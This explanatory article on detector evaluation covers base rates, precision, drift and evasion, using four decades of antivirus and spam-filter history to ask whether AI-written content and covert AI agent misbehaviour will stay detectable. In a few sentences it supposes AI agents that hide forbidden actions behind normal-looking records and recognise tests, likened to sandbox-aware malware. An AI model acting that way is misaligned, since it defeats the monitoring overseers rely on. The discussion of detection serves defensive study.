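# Will AI-written content and covert AI misbehaviour stay detectable? Evidence from malware and spam

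## How detectors are measured, and why rare targets are hard

A detector is a program that labels an item, such as a file, an email, an essay or a log of a program's activity, as belonging to a target class or not. Antivirus programs look for malware, which is software written to do harm, and spam filters look for unwanted bulk mail. The spread of language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text to write more of it, has created demand for detectors of two new targets. One is AI-generated content, which is text, images, audio or video that a model produced and that someone may present as human work. The other is covert misbehaviour by AI agents, which are language models that act on a computer by running commands, editing files or sending messages. An agent misbehaves covertly when it does something its operators have forbidden and leaves them a record that looks normal.

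The direct record on whether AI-written content and covert AI misbehaviour stay detectable as models improve is short. The record for malware and spam is much longer, because their makers have spent about four decades changing their output to get past detectors, and defenders have kept counts. Communications of the ACM's *The Future of Misuse Detection* traces research on spotting attacks, insider abuse and malware back to the early 1980s. It names difficulties that persist today and have counterparts in AI detection: methods that cover only part of the problem, too many false alarms and missed detections, and normal behaviour that shifts over time. The comparison is limited because an AI agent may be able to react to the detector examining it, which a computer virus cannot do.

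### Counting hits and errors

A spam filter might examine 1,000 emails, of which 100 are spam. The base rate, the share of examined items that belong to the target class, is then 10%. Suppose the filter flags 90 of the spam messages and 45 of the 900 legitimate ones. Its true positive rate is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and the ten spam messages it doesn't flag are misses. Its false positive rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged items that belong to the target class, is 90 out of 135, or 67%.

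The same 45 letters are 5% of the innocent mail and 33% of the flagged mail, so a reader who confuses the two figures will badly misjudge the filter. Specialists also confuse them. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, collected published definitions of "false alarm rate" and found that some papers define it as the share of innocent items flagged, some as the share of alarms that are false, and some as the share of attacks missed, which involves no alarms. One review article compared such figures as if they measured the same thing.

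Most detectors produce a score, and a threshold decides which scores count as a flag. If the filter's owner raises the threshold so that the filter now flags 70 spam messages and nine innocent ones, the true positive rate drops to 70% and the false positive rate to 1%, while precision rises to 89%. A true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold, because any detector can reach a true positive rate of 100% by flagging everything.

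Several measures combine the two sides of this trade-off into one number. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and true positive rate, which is twice their product divided by their sum. It is 0.77 at the lower threshold and 0.78 at the higher one, so the two settings look interchangeable even though they differ in how much legitimate email they block. Where one kind of error is worse than the other, evaluators can change the weights. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security incidents, uses a variant that gives the true positive rate nine times the weight of precision.

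Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is a worse measure. The filter scores 94.5% at the lower threshold, but a filter that never flags anything would score 90%. Erbacher calls accuracy irrelevant for security work because correct labels on harmless items far outnumber all the others. Accuracy can also hide a large drop in detection. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues trained and tested an Android malware detector on two collections of apps. The harmless apps in both came from Google's own store, while the malware came from Chinese app markets in the first collection and from Google's store in the second. The true positive rate fell from 96% on the first collection to 85% on the second, but accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%.

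The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold loosens. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen target item scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. If two spam messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three innocent ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the spam message scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the area is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

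The area under the ROC curve is useful for comparing two detectors, but it ignores the base rate and includes thresholds with too many false positives for practical use. Arp and colleagues drew the curve for an artificial case with one target per hundred innocent items. The curve looks excellent, and at one point on it the detector catches 99% of targets with a 1% false positive rate. At that point, however, the detector produces about 100 false flags for every 99 true ones. For rare targets, they recommend reporting precision together with the true positive rate, and reading the ROC curve only up to a false positive rate that the user can tolerate.

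### Drift and evasion

All these figures describe a detector's performance on one collection of items at one time, but the items change. Drift is any change over time in the items a detector receives, whatever the cause. For example, a company might install new accounting software, and its ordinary network traffic would stop resembling the traffic the detector was trained on. Evasion is the narrower case in which someone alters an item so that a detector misses it while the item still serves its purpose. Either can cause detector decay, the loss of accuracy in a detector that nobody updates. Arp and colleagues point out that researchers have often overstated how well malware detectors perform by mixing past and present samples in training, which hides the decay.

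Drift and evasion call for different remedies. Drift is not a response to the detector, so retraining on fresh items will often restore accuracy until the data change again. An evader, however, adapts to the retrained detector. Defenders should therefore track the adaptation cost, which is the money, time or lost quality the evader must accept to get past the detector again. A detector that fails every month may still be worth running if each new evasion takes the evader a month's work.

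Published tests rarely separate the two. In August 2000, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* reviewed the available trials of intrusion detectors, programs that search a computer's records for signs of a break-in. In the largest trial, which a laboratory ran for the US defence research agency DARPA, true positive rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors, but false positive rates did not rise correspondingly. Axelsson suspected that the testers had varied the attacks but left the innocent background traffic much the same, so half of the drift problem went untested. He also expected that once vendors sold such products, attackers would obtain the detection rules and change their techniques to evade them. Two decades later, Arp and colleagues found that more than half of the 30 leading security papers they examined still treated such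 attackers inadequately, at least in part.

### Bayes' rule for alarms

Even a detector that never decays and that nobody tries to evade can be useless if its target is rare. The reason is arithmetic. Let a detector examine N items, and let b be the base rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. There are b × N target items, and the detector flags t × b × N of them. There are (1 − b) × N innocent items, and it flags f × (1 − b) × N of those. Precision is the first count of flags divided by the total, and N cancels:

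precision = (t × b) / (t × b + f × (1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule, the theorem that converts the probability of a flag given a target into the probability of a target given a flag. It is easier to remember in terms of odds. The odds that a flag is right equal t/f multiplied by b/(1 − b). For flags to be right more often than wrong, t/f must therefore exceed the number of innocent items per target. Since t cannot exceed 1, a detector of very rare targets can meet that condition only if f is very small.

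Axelsson applied the rule to a modest installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. He assumed that each day it writes a million audit records and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. So 20 records in a million are hostile, a base rate of 1 in 50,000. A detector with a perfect true positive rate and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would flag all 20 hostile records and about ten innocent ones, so its precision would be about 66%. With a more realistic true positive rate of 70%, it would flag 14 hostile records and the same ten innocent ones, and precision would fall only to 58%. But if the false positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, the detector would flag about a thousand innocent records, and precision would fall to 2% even if it caught every hostile one.

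Axelsson's other example is a medical test, and the same numbers apply to detectors. Suppose a detector catches 99% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of innocent items, and that 1 in 10,000 items is a target (the base rate). Among a million items there are 100 targets, of which it flags 99. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent items. Of its 10,098 flags, 99 are correct, or about 1%. Most people, told only that the test is "99% accurate", guess a far higher share because they neglect the base rate, which is the fallacy in Axelsson's title.

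The table gives the precision of a detector with a 99% true positive rate under various conditions.

| Base rate | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 66% |

AI-written content and covert AI misbehaviour may well fall in different parts of the table. If one essay in ten in a class is machine-written, a detector with 1% false positives will be right for about 92% of the essays it flags, and the difficulty is what happens to the students who wrote the other 8%. A company searching for one hostile act among tens of thousands of routine ones by its AI agents is in the last rows, where almost all of the same detector's alarms are false.

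Axelsson found no experiments in computer security on how precise a detector must be for people to keep paying attention to its alarms, so he borrowed from studies of power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested to him that most operators would lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms were false. The analogy is loose, but his point does not depend on the exact figure. When targets are rare, items that raise no alarm are almost never targets. In the example with a million items, the detector does not flag 989,902 of them, and only one of those is a target. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a detector that flagged nothing would also be right 99.99% of the time.

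### What happened on real alert streams

Axelsson compared the detectors of his day with his requirement of 1 false alarm in 100,000. The best detectors that matched known attack patterns came close. Detectors that flagged unusual behaviour, the only kind with much chance of catching a new type of attack, had false positive rates tens to thousands of times too high. Erbacher repeated the exercise two decades later and found little improvement. He took a network that receives 2.5 terabytes of data a day (a 2011 figure), divided that traffic into packets (the small units in which networks carry data), and assumed that a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them. That makes about 442,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alarms an hour, the organisation would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift.

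Erbacher's figure is better evidence about how researchers report results than about how companies defend themselves, because it assumes that a person inspects every flagged packet separately, which no sensible operator would do. He quotes a survey in which 37% of security executives at large firms reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour. This suggests that working systems either group the flags or don't use detectors of this kind.

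Stamp (2022), in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, built a detector for the misuse of legitimate Windows programs, which attackers favour because it leaves no suspicious file behind. The detector's precision averaged 99.8% in the laboratory. In a trial with 83 malicious commands, some of them from its own training data, it caught all 83, while Microsoft's Defender caught eight. When Stamp ran it on live commands from many client machines, it produced far more false positives than expected. The laboratory data had few harmless commands per malicious one, because Stamp had balanced the two classes with synthetic examples, and precision at one base rate does not carry over to another. Stamp advised against letting such a detector raise alerts by itself, at least without some filter behind it.

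*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, gives the most detailed count of a real alert stream. The researchers obtained 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre, covering 2018 to 2022, and sorted the 14.4 million from the last 20 months by cause. Successful attacks accounted for 1,114 alerts, about one in 13,000, and failed attacks for 27%. At least 49% were what security staff call benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity was legitimate, such as a security firm probing the centre's defences at its request. The researchers could not explain the remaining 24%. These figures come from one centre with an unusually open network, and the proportions elsewhere may differ.

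The precision of this system is about 0.01% if the target is a successful attack, and at least 27% if failed attacks count too. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports interviews with analysts who drew the same distinction. They worked at seven security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks. The title comes from one analyst's estimate of the share of false alarms. On closer questioning, most of these turned out to be benign triggers, such as a correct warning about an outdated version of Java that the company had decided to keep. Others were mistakes. For example, one customer sold a piece of furniture whose name resembled a database command, and each sale set off an alarm for a database attack.

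So part of the apparent base-rate problem comes from how the target is defined, and better detection would not remove it. AI text raises a similar difficulty, because a teacher must decide whether an essay written by a student and then polished by a model counts as AI-written before anyone can measure a detector's error rate.

Low base rates are still a problem, however. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a review of 119 publications, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) name them as a primary cause of alert fatigue, the tendency of overloaded staff to skim, suppress or ignore alerts. The standard cautionary example is the 2013 theft of card data from the US retailer Target. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount it, a newly bought detection tool found the malware, a team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to headquarters in Minneapolis,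 and nobody there acted on it.

### When a weak flag is enough

A detector with low precision can still be useful if a quick second check can sort the items it flags. Suppose 1 in 10,000 items is a target, and 1 in 100 flagged items is. A flagged item is then 100 times more likely than average to be a target. Security teams have long worked on this principle. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) observes that most research has tried to make alerts easier to handle without changing the rules that generate them.

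The same formula covers two stages if the second check's errors are independent of the first's, meaning that an innocent item that fooled the first detector is no more likely than any other innocent item to fool the second, and likewise for missed targets. The odds are then multiplied by a second factor, t/f for the new check. The example again starts with a million items, including 100 targets. An automatic check keeps 95% of the targets and wrongly keeps 1% of the innocent items (both rates are assumed), and a human analyst reads whatever is left. *SIR-Bench* gives realistic figures for the analyst, with experienced staff recognising about 85 to 90% of true alerts and dismissing 70 to 80% of false ones. The table uses the better end of both ranges.

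| Stage | Items it examines | Targets still flagged | Innocent items still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 1,000,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Second automatic check | 10,098 | 94 | 100 | 48% |
| Human analyst | 194 | 85 | 20 | 81% |

At Erbacher's pace of 12 alarms an hour, the analyst needs about 16 hours for the 194 items. Without the second check, the analyst would have to read 10,098 items, which would take about 840 hours. About 2,000 innocent items would still remain among 89 targets after this review, for a precision of 4%. Human judgement alone does not make up for a weak detector. This is supported by a field study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, in which Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed twelve employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of the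 cases correctly, which is a respectable score for a hard task, but their error rate is still far too high for rare targets.

A program can also rank flags instead of passing or rejecting each one, so that analysts work down the list until their time runs out. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested a scheme that scores each alert by its severity and by the alerts around it, such as how many different rules fired on the same machine within the hour. Across eight sets of alerts, the average area under the ROC curve was 0.92, against 0.72 for sorting by severity alone. One set held 9,186 alerts, of which 44 were true, and the top tenth of the ranked list contained 43 of them. An analyst who read only that tenth would find about one true alert in 21, compared with one in 209 in the unsorted list. Seven of the eight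 sets came from test networks with simulated users, though the scheme also did very well on the one recorded at a real company. Field evidence for such methods is limited. Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small part of the 87 core studies in their review had tested a system in a working security centre.

The result in the example above depends heavily on the assumption that the two checks make independent errors, which is probably false in most real cases. Suppose that one in 20 of the innocent items flagged by the first detector looks so much like a target that the second check always flags it too. Both checks then flag about 500 of these lookalikes, and precision after the second check is 14% instead of 48%. Benign triggers are items of this sort. The security firms hired to probe the supercomputing centre accounted for 2.7 million alerts, and a second program reading the same traffic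 would presumably have flagged them again, because the traffic did resemble an attack. The best second check uses information that the first detector did not have, such as the list of the firms' addresses that resolved these alerts.

A second check also cannot recover items that the first detector missed. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could match against the alert records, four could not be detected by the network alerts, so sorting those alerts would not have brought them to an analyst's attention. Each further stage can only lower the overall true positive rate, which in the worked example falls from 99% to 94% and then 85%. This helps evaders, because an item needs to get past only one stage to escape detection.

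## Computer viruses and antivirus software since the 1980s

In the early 1980s Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, studied programs that copy themselves into other programs. He called them viruses and proved that no detector can recognise them all without error. The proof does not cover detectors that sometimes make mistakes, so companies were still able to sell antivirus software. The practical questions have been how many mistakes these detectors make and how much effort it takes malware authors to cause them.

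### Cohen's proof

Cohen defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) gave a five-step argument by contradiction, and his 1987 article *Computer Viruses* became the standard reference for the result.

1. Suppose that someone has written a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D always finishes and correctly answers whether that program is a virus.
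2. D is itself a program, so another program can contain a copy of it. Imagine a program C that first runs D on C itself and then acts on the answer.
3. If D answers that C is a virus, C does nothing more. It infects no other program, so it isn't a virus, and D was wrong.
4. If D answers that C is not a virus, C infects another program. That makes it a virus, and D was wrong again.
5. D has to give one of these two answers, and both are wrong. So D cannot exist.

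Detecting viruses by watching what a program does has the same problem as detecting them by reading its code. Cohen's example was a compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program. A compiler that produces a new version of itself fits his definition of a virus, although nobody would want to block it. Whether it does harm depends on the source code it receives, so the detector would have to judge that code by its appearance, which Cohen had already shown to be impossible. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list related tasks that theorists have also proved impossible, including deciding whether a program will behave differently when some trigger occurs.

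The proof applies to a detector that is right about every possible program, and it does not show how often an imperfect one must fail. C is a contrived program, and a detector that misjudges it could still be right about every program people actually run. Cohen himself noted that defenders might accept many false positives and some misses if the detector caught a large number of viruses.

A detector can also limit its errors to false positives by blocking every program that it cannot show to be harmless. If it blocks C, C infects nothing, and the only error is a false positive on a program that nobody needed. The drawback is that the detector also blocks ordinary programs that it cannot show to be harmless.

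The result also changes when the length of a virus is limited. Balzarotti's lecture slides, *A short history of Malware Research*, cite a 2003 paper by Diomidis Spinellis on this case. Identifying such viruses reliably is possible in principle but NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. However, a detector that tolerates rare false positives can finish in time proportional to the length of the file.

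Cohen also argued that for any particular virus there is a detector that can catch it, and that for any particular detector there is a virus that can get past it. Theorists later found an exception to the first claim when they proved that certain evolving viruses escape every error-free detector. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) presents this result alongside Cohen's own. The second claim has held up well. Cohen expected viruses and defences to evolve together, and he advised defenders to use a variety of methods so that no single virus could beat them all. He also saw that an attacker who knows a detector's threshold can keep a virus below it, but may have to make the virus spread more slowly to do so.

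### Detection methods and the responses to them

The first widely used detection method was to scan files for signatures, which are sequences of bytes that occur in a known virus and hardly anywhere else. According to Balzarotti, Cohen calculated in 1991 that this was impractical, and Kumar and Spafford replied a year later that scanners were flexible and disrupted people's work very little. By 1994 Kephart and Arnold had automated the selection of signatures. Their program extracted sequences of 12 to 36 bytes from files infected with the same virus, then used a large collection of harmless programs to estimate how often each sequence would cause a false alarm.

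Creating a signature requires a sample of the virus, and the signature works only on copies that contain the same bytes. Malware authors responded with polymorphism, in which each copy of a program has different bytes but does the same thing, and with packing, which compresses or encrypts a program's code until it runs. Software can make these changes automatically, so each new version takes the author almost no effort.

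The code inside malware's packing may hardly change. *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families* (Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia, 2012) examined more than 3,500 samples from three malware families, collected over five years, after removing their packing. The statistical properties of the code stayed nearly constant, and a detector retrained on newer samples was hardly more accurate than the original. The researchers warned that three families may not represent malware in general. In these three, though, malware writers were evading detection by changing the packing, and a detector that could analyse the code inside would have needed few updates.

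Antivirus developers tried to catch viruses that nobody had yet analysed by using heuristics, which are rules about suspicious features, such as code that writes to the part of a disk from which the computer starts. Virus writers could hide or avoid many of these features, and some legitimate programs had them too. In 1995 Lo, Levitt and Olsson therefore looked for signs so basic that a program could not do a particular kind of harm without showing them. A rule based on such a sign is harder to evade, because the virus writer has to give up the harmful act to avoid it.

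Emulators and sandboxes dealt with packing more directly. An emulator imitates a computer in software, so that an antivirus program can briefly run a suspicious file there and let it unpack itself. A sandbox is a fuller imitation, isolated from real data, that records what the program does. Malware authors responded with programs that check whether they are running in an emulator or sandbox and, if so, behave harmlessly or wait. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 40 to 80% of malware evades sandboxes in some way. Testers face the same difficulty with AI agents that can recognise a test.

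Antivirus companies also began to monitor programs running on the user's own machine, where malware has to act to achieve anything. But the program is already running when the antivirus product checks it, so the product must stop it in time or undo its changes. Attackers can also carry out much of an attack through legitimate programs already on the computer, which is the kind of misuse that Stamp's detector targeted.

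Antivirus companies next added cloud reputation, which lets a product check an unfamiliar file against the company's servers. The servers may have records of how many other computers have the file and whether anyone has reported it. Attackers also don't have access to the part of the detection method kept on the servers. *Malware Protection Test* (2026), from the independent testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, gives this as a reason malware authors cannot adapt quickly to new rules. A new file has no reputation, which makes it suspicious, so attackers have exploited the reputation of trusted software publishers.

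Balzarotti traces the use of machine learning in virus detection to a 1995 neural network for viruses that infect a disk's start-up area. A 2001 study by Schultz and colleagues reached about 97% accuracy on new malicious programs, with false positive rates of 3.8 to 6%. At those rates, scanning a computer with 10,000 harmless program files would produce 380 to 600 false alarms. Learned detectors also introduced a new weakness, because an attacker can search for small changes that lower a file's score without affecting what the file does.

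None of these methods replaced the earlier ones. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) reports that current products usually run them in sequence. Signatures come first because they take only hundredths of a second. A learned model then examines the file without running it, in a fraction of a second. If the file is still doubtful, the product analyses its behaviour, which often takes several seconds. Balzarotti's comparison supports combining the methods. It found that features of the file itself work very well on known malware, and better than behaviour does, but that behaviour is a better guide to new malware.

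Companies keep the details of these systems secret, so Ponte and colleagues built their own to see how it would fail. Attackers who knew more about the system evaded it more successfully. Filtering files in stages saved computing time but also gave attackers more opportunities to evade detection, because the later stages never check a file that an early stage labels harmless with high confidence.

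### How well antivirus works

In March 2026 AV-Comparatives tested 20 consumer antivirus products on 10,000 malware samples. It scanned each sample without an internet connection and then with one, and finally ran any that the product had not detected. On average the products detected 91.2% of samples offline and 96.8% online. Including those blocked when run, they prevented lasting damage from 99.79% of samples. Connecting to the internet helped Panda's product most, raising its detection rate from 56% to 88%.

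The products raised between two and 54 false alarms on the laboratory's collection of clean files. F-Secure and TotalAV had the best protection rate, with two misses each, but lost the top award because each raised 19 false alarms. Microsoft's Defender, which comes free with Windows, missed seven samples and raised three false alarms.

These results are impressive, but the malware was recent rather than new. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February, so the companies had roughly a month to learn about them. However, the laboratory made the test harder by removing some of the older samples that every product had caught.

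New, purpose-built attacks succeed more often. AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025* (2025) tested eight products against 15 attacks that the laboratory wrote using various evasion methods. Each product blocked between 12 and 15 of them, and none blocked the legitimate activity in the test. Together, the products stopped 107 of 120 attempts, so about one in nine succeeded, compared with about one in 480 in the March test. Fifteen attacks are too few for a precise rate, and the figure probably understates how often the industry's products fail, because companies could opt out and most of those in the laboratory's main series did.

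Kaya and colleagues studied the last layer of protection, which judges a program by its behaviour on a user's machine. They used an antivirus company's records of about a million program runs on customers' computers in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. The roughly 900 malicious programs in these records had all got past the company's earlier layers and infected customers' computers. The researchers trained three published types of detector on records from either sandboxes or customers' computers. The table gives approximate results for the best type, with the threshold set so that 1% of harmless programs raised an alarm.

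| Training records | Test records | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox, standard collection of files | 95% |
| Sandbox | Sandbox, with a mix of files like the one that reaches the last layer | 60% |
| Sandbox | Users' machines | 17% |
| Users' machines | Users' machines | 49% |

The drop from 95% to 60% comes from the choice of files. Standard collections contain many old, well-known malware families that signatures would already have stopped, while the last layer receives the harder files that remain. Unfamiliar malware is much harder to detect even inside the sandbox, where one detector caught 96% of malware from known families but 38% of other malware.

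Most of the remaining loss comes from the change of environment from sandboxes to real machines. Related malicious programs leave very similar records in a sandbox, but on real machines even a single program may behave differently from one computer to the next. The detectors also learned to treat very short records as a sign of malware, because sandbox-aware malware often stops early in a sandbox. This pattern was absent on users' machines.

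Harmless programs also looked different outside the sandbox. Kaya and colleagues added a filter to reject unfamiliar records, and tuned it to reject 10% of the sandbox test records. On users' machines it rejected 53% of the malicious records and 39% of the harmless ones. Axelsson suspected that the DARPA trial had not tested this half of the drift problem, the change in harmless records. The detector's performance also fell as soon as it moved to real machines, whereas Android malware classifiers tested on later years got worse gradually. Training methods designed to correct for these differences raised the two lowest rates in the table only to 22% and 52%.

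These percentages do not mean that antivirus software misses most malware, because the earlier layers had already removed the easy cases and the detectors were research models trained on 2018 data, not commercial products. In the March 2026 test, running the files exposed about 93% of the samples that had survived the online scan, whereas the best research detector caught about half of the malware that reached it on users' machines. Part of the gap may be due to eight years of progress and the other tools in commercial products, but part is probably due to the month the antivirus companies had to prepare.

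That month matters because malware files are short-lived. In Kaya and colleagues' data, 67% of the recorded runs of an average malicious program took place within 24 hours of its first appearance, so a signature that arrived a day later would have been too late to stop them.

Precision was less of a problem than in the alert streams described earlier, because about one in 21 programs in the test was malware. At that rate, about 71% of alarms from the detector trained on users' machines would be correct, compared with a little under half for the detector trained in a sandbox.

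### What it costs to disguise malware

Criminals can buy services that help malware evade detection. One, known as "crypting", disguises the malware. Another, counter-antivirus testing, lets a customer check which antivirus products detect a file before releasing it. Testing services exist partly because public scanning sites such as VirusTotal share uploaded files with antivirus companies. Disguising malware takes skill and repeated effort, and Krebs on Security (2023) reported that most serious cybercriminals leave this work to a handful of trusted specialists.

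The best-documented prices come from a Romanian case. According to Toulas, in *Romanian Police Arrested Two Malware Service Operators*, the suspects' services charged $7 to $40 to test malware and $40 to $300 to disguise it, depending on the licence. Two of the services had an estimated 1,560 customers, who used them for about 3,000 strains of malware. At the top price, a customer who infected 1,000 computers would have spent 30 cents per computer on disguising the malware.

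Some buyers renewed the disguise often. *Russian national sentenced for providing crypting service for Kelihos botnet* (2021) describes a custom system that let the operator of Kelihos, a network of hijacked computers, disguise his malware several times a day. A defender who needed a day to produce a new signature would always have lagged behind. Such frequent renewal also suggests that each disguise soon stopped working, so detection imposed a running cost, though one that a large criminal business could easily afford.

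Police have increasingly gone after the sellers. In May 2025 American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized four web domains and a server that offered services for disguising and testing malware. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, reports in *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* that investigators had made undercover purchases and found links to ransomware groups, which lock victims' data and demand payment. The targets included AVCheck, which the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* calls one of the largest testing services in the world. In January 2026 Dutch police arrested its alleged operator at Schiphol airport. He had moved to the United Arab Emirates around the time of the seizure, according to SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands*.

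The seizures were part of Operation Endgame, an international campaign against services for cybercriminals that was still running in November 2026. That month, Otto (2026) reported in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* on a round of the campaign in which Europol and nine countries targeted three malware networks. Counts of domains, servers and arrests measure police work, but not whether a disguise became harder to buy, or for how long.

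In a case from May 2026, Microsoft obtained a court order against Fox Tempest, a group that sold a service making malware look as if it came from a legitimate software publisher. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) reports prices of $5,000, $7,500 and $9,000, with faster service at the higher prices. When Microsoft's investigators tried to buy again after the court order, the seller told them the service was no longer working properly and suggested the business was moving elsewhere, according to Axios' *Microsoft disrupts service selling fake certificates to ransomware gangs* (2026). A Microsoft executive told reporters that such actions make crime "harder and more expensive", but that the criminals would adapt.

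Fox Tempest's cheapest plan cost about 17 times as much as the most expensive disguise in the Romanian case. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the two prices come from different years and bought different things, but it suggests that faking a trusted identity costs much more than making malware look unfamiliar.

### Defences that do not depend on recognising malware

Fox Tempest sold a way around code signing. A publisher signs a program with a cryptographic key, and a certificate from a trusted authority links that key to the publisher's verified identity. The user's computer can then check who signed the program and whether anyone has altered it since. A valid signature is evidence of origin but does not show that the program is harmless. Fox Tempest obtained certificates through Microsoft's own signing service, very probably with the stolen identities of people in the United States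 and Canada. Its customers used the certificates to pass off malware as programs such as Microsoft Teams.

Defenders can revoke certificates, as Microsoft did with more than 1,000 of Fox Tempest's. Once a computer receives notice of a revocation, it can treat all files signed with that certificate as untrusted, however different they look. The seller then needs new certificates, and new identities if the certificate authority has blocked the old ones. Even without revocation, Fox Tempest's certificates lasted only 72 hours, so the group needed a constant supply. Buyers with enough money could still afford the service. Microsoft linked it to several ransomware groups and observed proceeds in the millions.

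Allowlisting keeps a list of approved programs, whereas a detector looks for malicious ones. Antivirus products use such lists mainly to avoid false alarms, and AV-Comparatives notes that false alarms can increase when a product loses its connection to the list in the cloud. A stricter system runs only the programs on its list. This is a practical version of the cautious detector that Cohen's proof allows, and polymorphism does not help a virus get past it, because the altered copies are not on the list either. Such a system suits a cash machine, which runs the same few programs for years, much better than a programmer's laptop, where new ones are created every day. AV-Comparatives observes that companies can forbid scripts on their employees' computers, but it marks down consumer products that block everything unfamiliar.

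App stores made a form of allowlisting acceptable to the general public. The store's owner checks each app and its developer, and can later remove the app and close the developer's account. By default, the phone installs only apps that the owner has approved. Cohen assumed that people who wanted to share programs widely might be unable to prevent infection, and phone users have given up some of their freedom to share programs. The owner's checks are also a form of detection, and they make mistakes. For example, one of the malware collections that Arp and colleagues used came from Google's own store.

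Some company still has to recognise each piece of malware, but sharing samples spreads that work. Once one company identifies a file, its competitors' products can soon detect it too, and an evader then has to get past all of them again. The testing organisation AV-TEST lists about 1.49 billion malware samples, so some cooperation is unavoidable. Companies also share detection software, and ten of the 20 products in the March 2026 test use one of three engines. This gives small companies good protection, but it reduces the variety that Cohen recommended, so an attacker who defeats one engine may defeat several products. Even with shared data, companies still disagree on the hard cases. In Kaya and colleagues' test set from users' machines, 28% of the programs were borderline, meaning that between one and 19 antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged them.

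Safer operating systems reduce the harm from undetected malware. They keep apps from accessing one another's data, ask the user before a program changes important settings, and install security updates automatically. A malicious program that gets past every detector may therefore have access to very little. An article in Communications of the ACM concludes that, in hindsight, the best strategy would have been to build systems much more carefully from the start. It also notes that operating systems still need frequent critical updates because people keep finding new flaws.

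## Android malware classifiers tested on later years

Android apps provide the best public record of how detectors get worse over time. AndroZoo, an archive at the University of Luxembourg, holds millions of apps from Google's store and other markets. Most come with a date and the verdicts of antivirus engines. Researchers can therefore train a classifier (a detector that learns from labelled examples) on apps from one year and, without retraining it, count its mistakes on apps from later years.

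### Tests that leak the future

Many researchers used to pool apps from all years, shuffle them, train a classifier on most of the pool and test it on the rest. This works when the items don't change over time, but malware comes in families of programs that share code, and shuffling puts members of nearly every family on both sides of the split. A classifier trained on a variant from March will easily recognise a relative from January, but a classifier used in January could not have trained on the March variant. Shuffled tests also contain almost no entirely new families, which cause much of the trouble in practice.

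*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this inflates results. It evaluated two published classifiers using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of which were malware. Drebin examines features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid examines patterns in how an app calls Android's built-in functions. The table gives each classifier's F1 score under four arrangements of the same data.

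| Arrangement | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Apps from all years shuffled together | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training apps newer than test apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row satisfies the three constraints that the researchers propose. First, every training app must be older than every test app. Similarly, a fair test of a detector of AI-written text would include text from language models released after the detector was trained. Second, the malware and the harmless apps in each test period must come from the same months. Otherwise the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by whether they use a function that Android introduced after the malware appeared. Third, the test must contain a realistic share of malware. Estimates for Android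 ranged from 6% to 19%, and the researchers chose 10%.

Ignoring the last constraint can hide decay completely. When malware made up 90% of both the training and the test apps, MaMaDroid scored 0.96, even though the training apps predated the test apps. With the same training apps but only 10% malware in the test, it scored 0.30. It caught the same share of malware both times, and only its precision changed. A program that flagged every app would score 0.95 on the first test, almost as high as MaMaDroid, and 0.18 on the second.

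### Measuring the area under time

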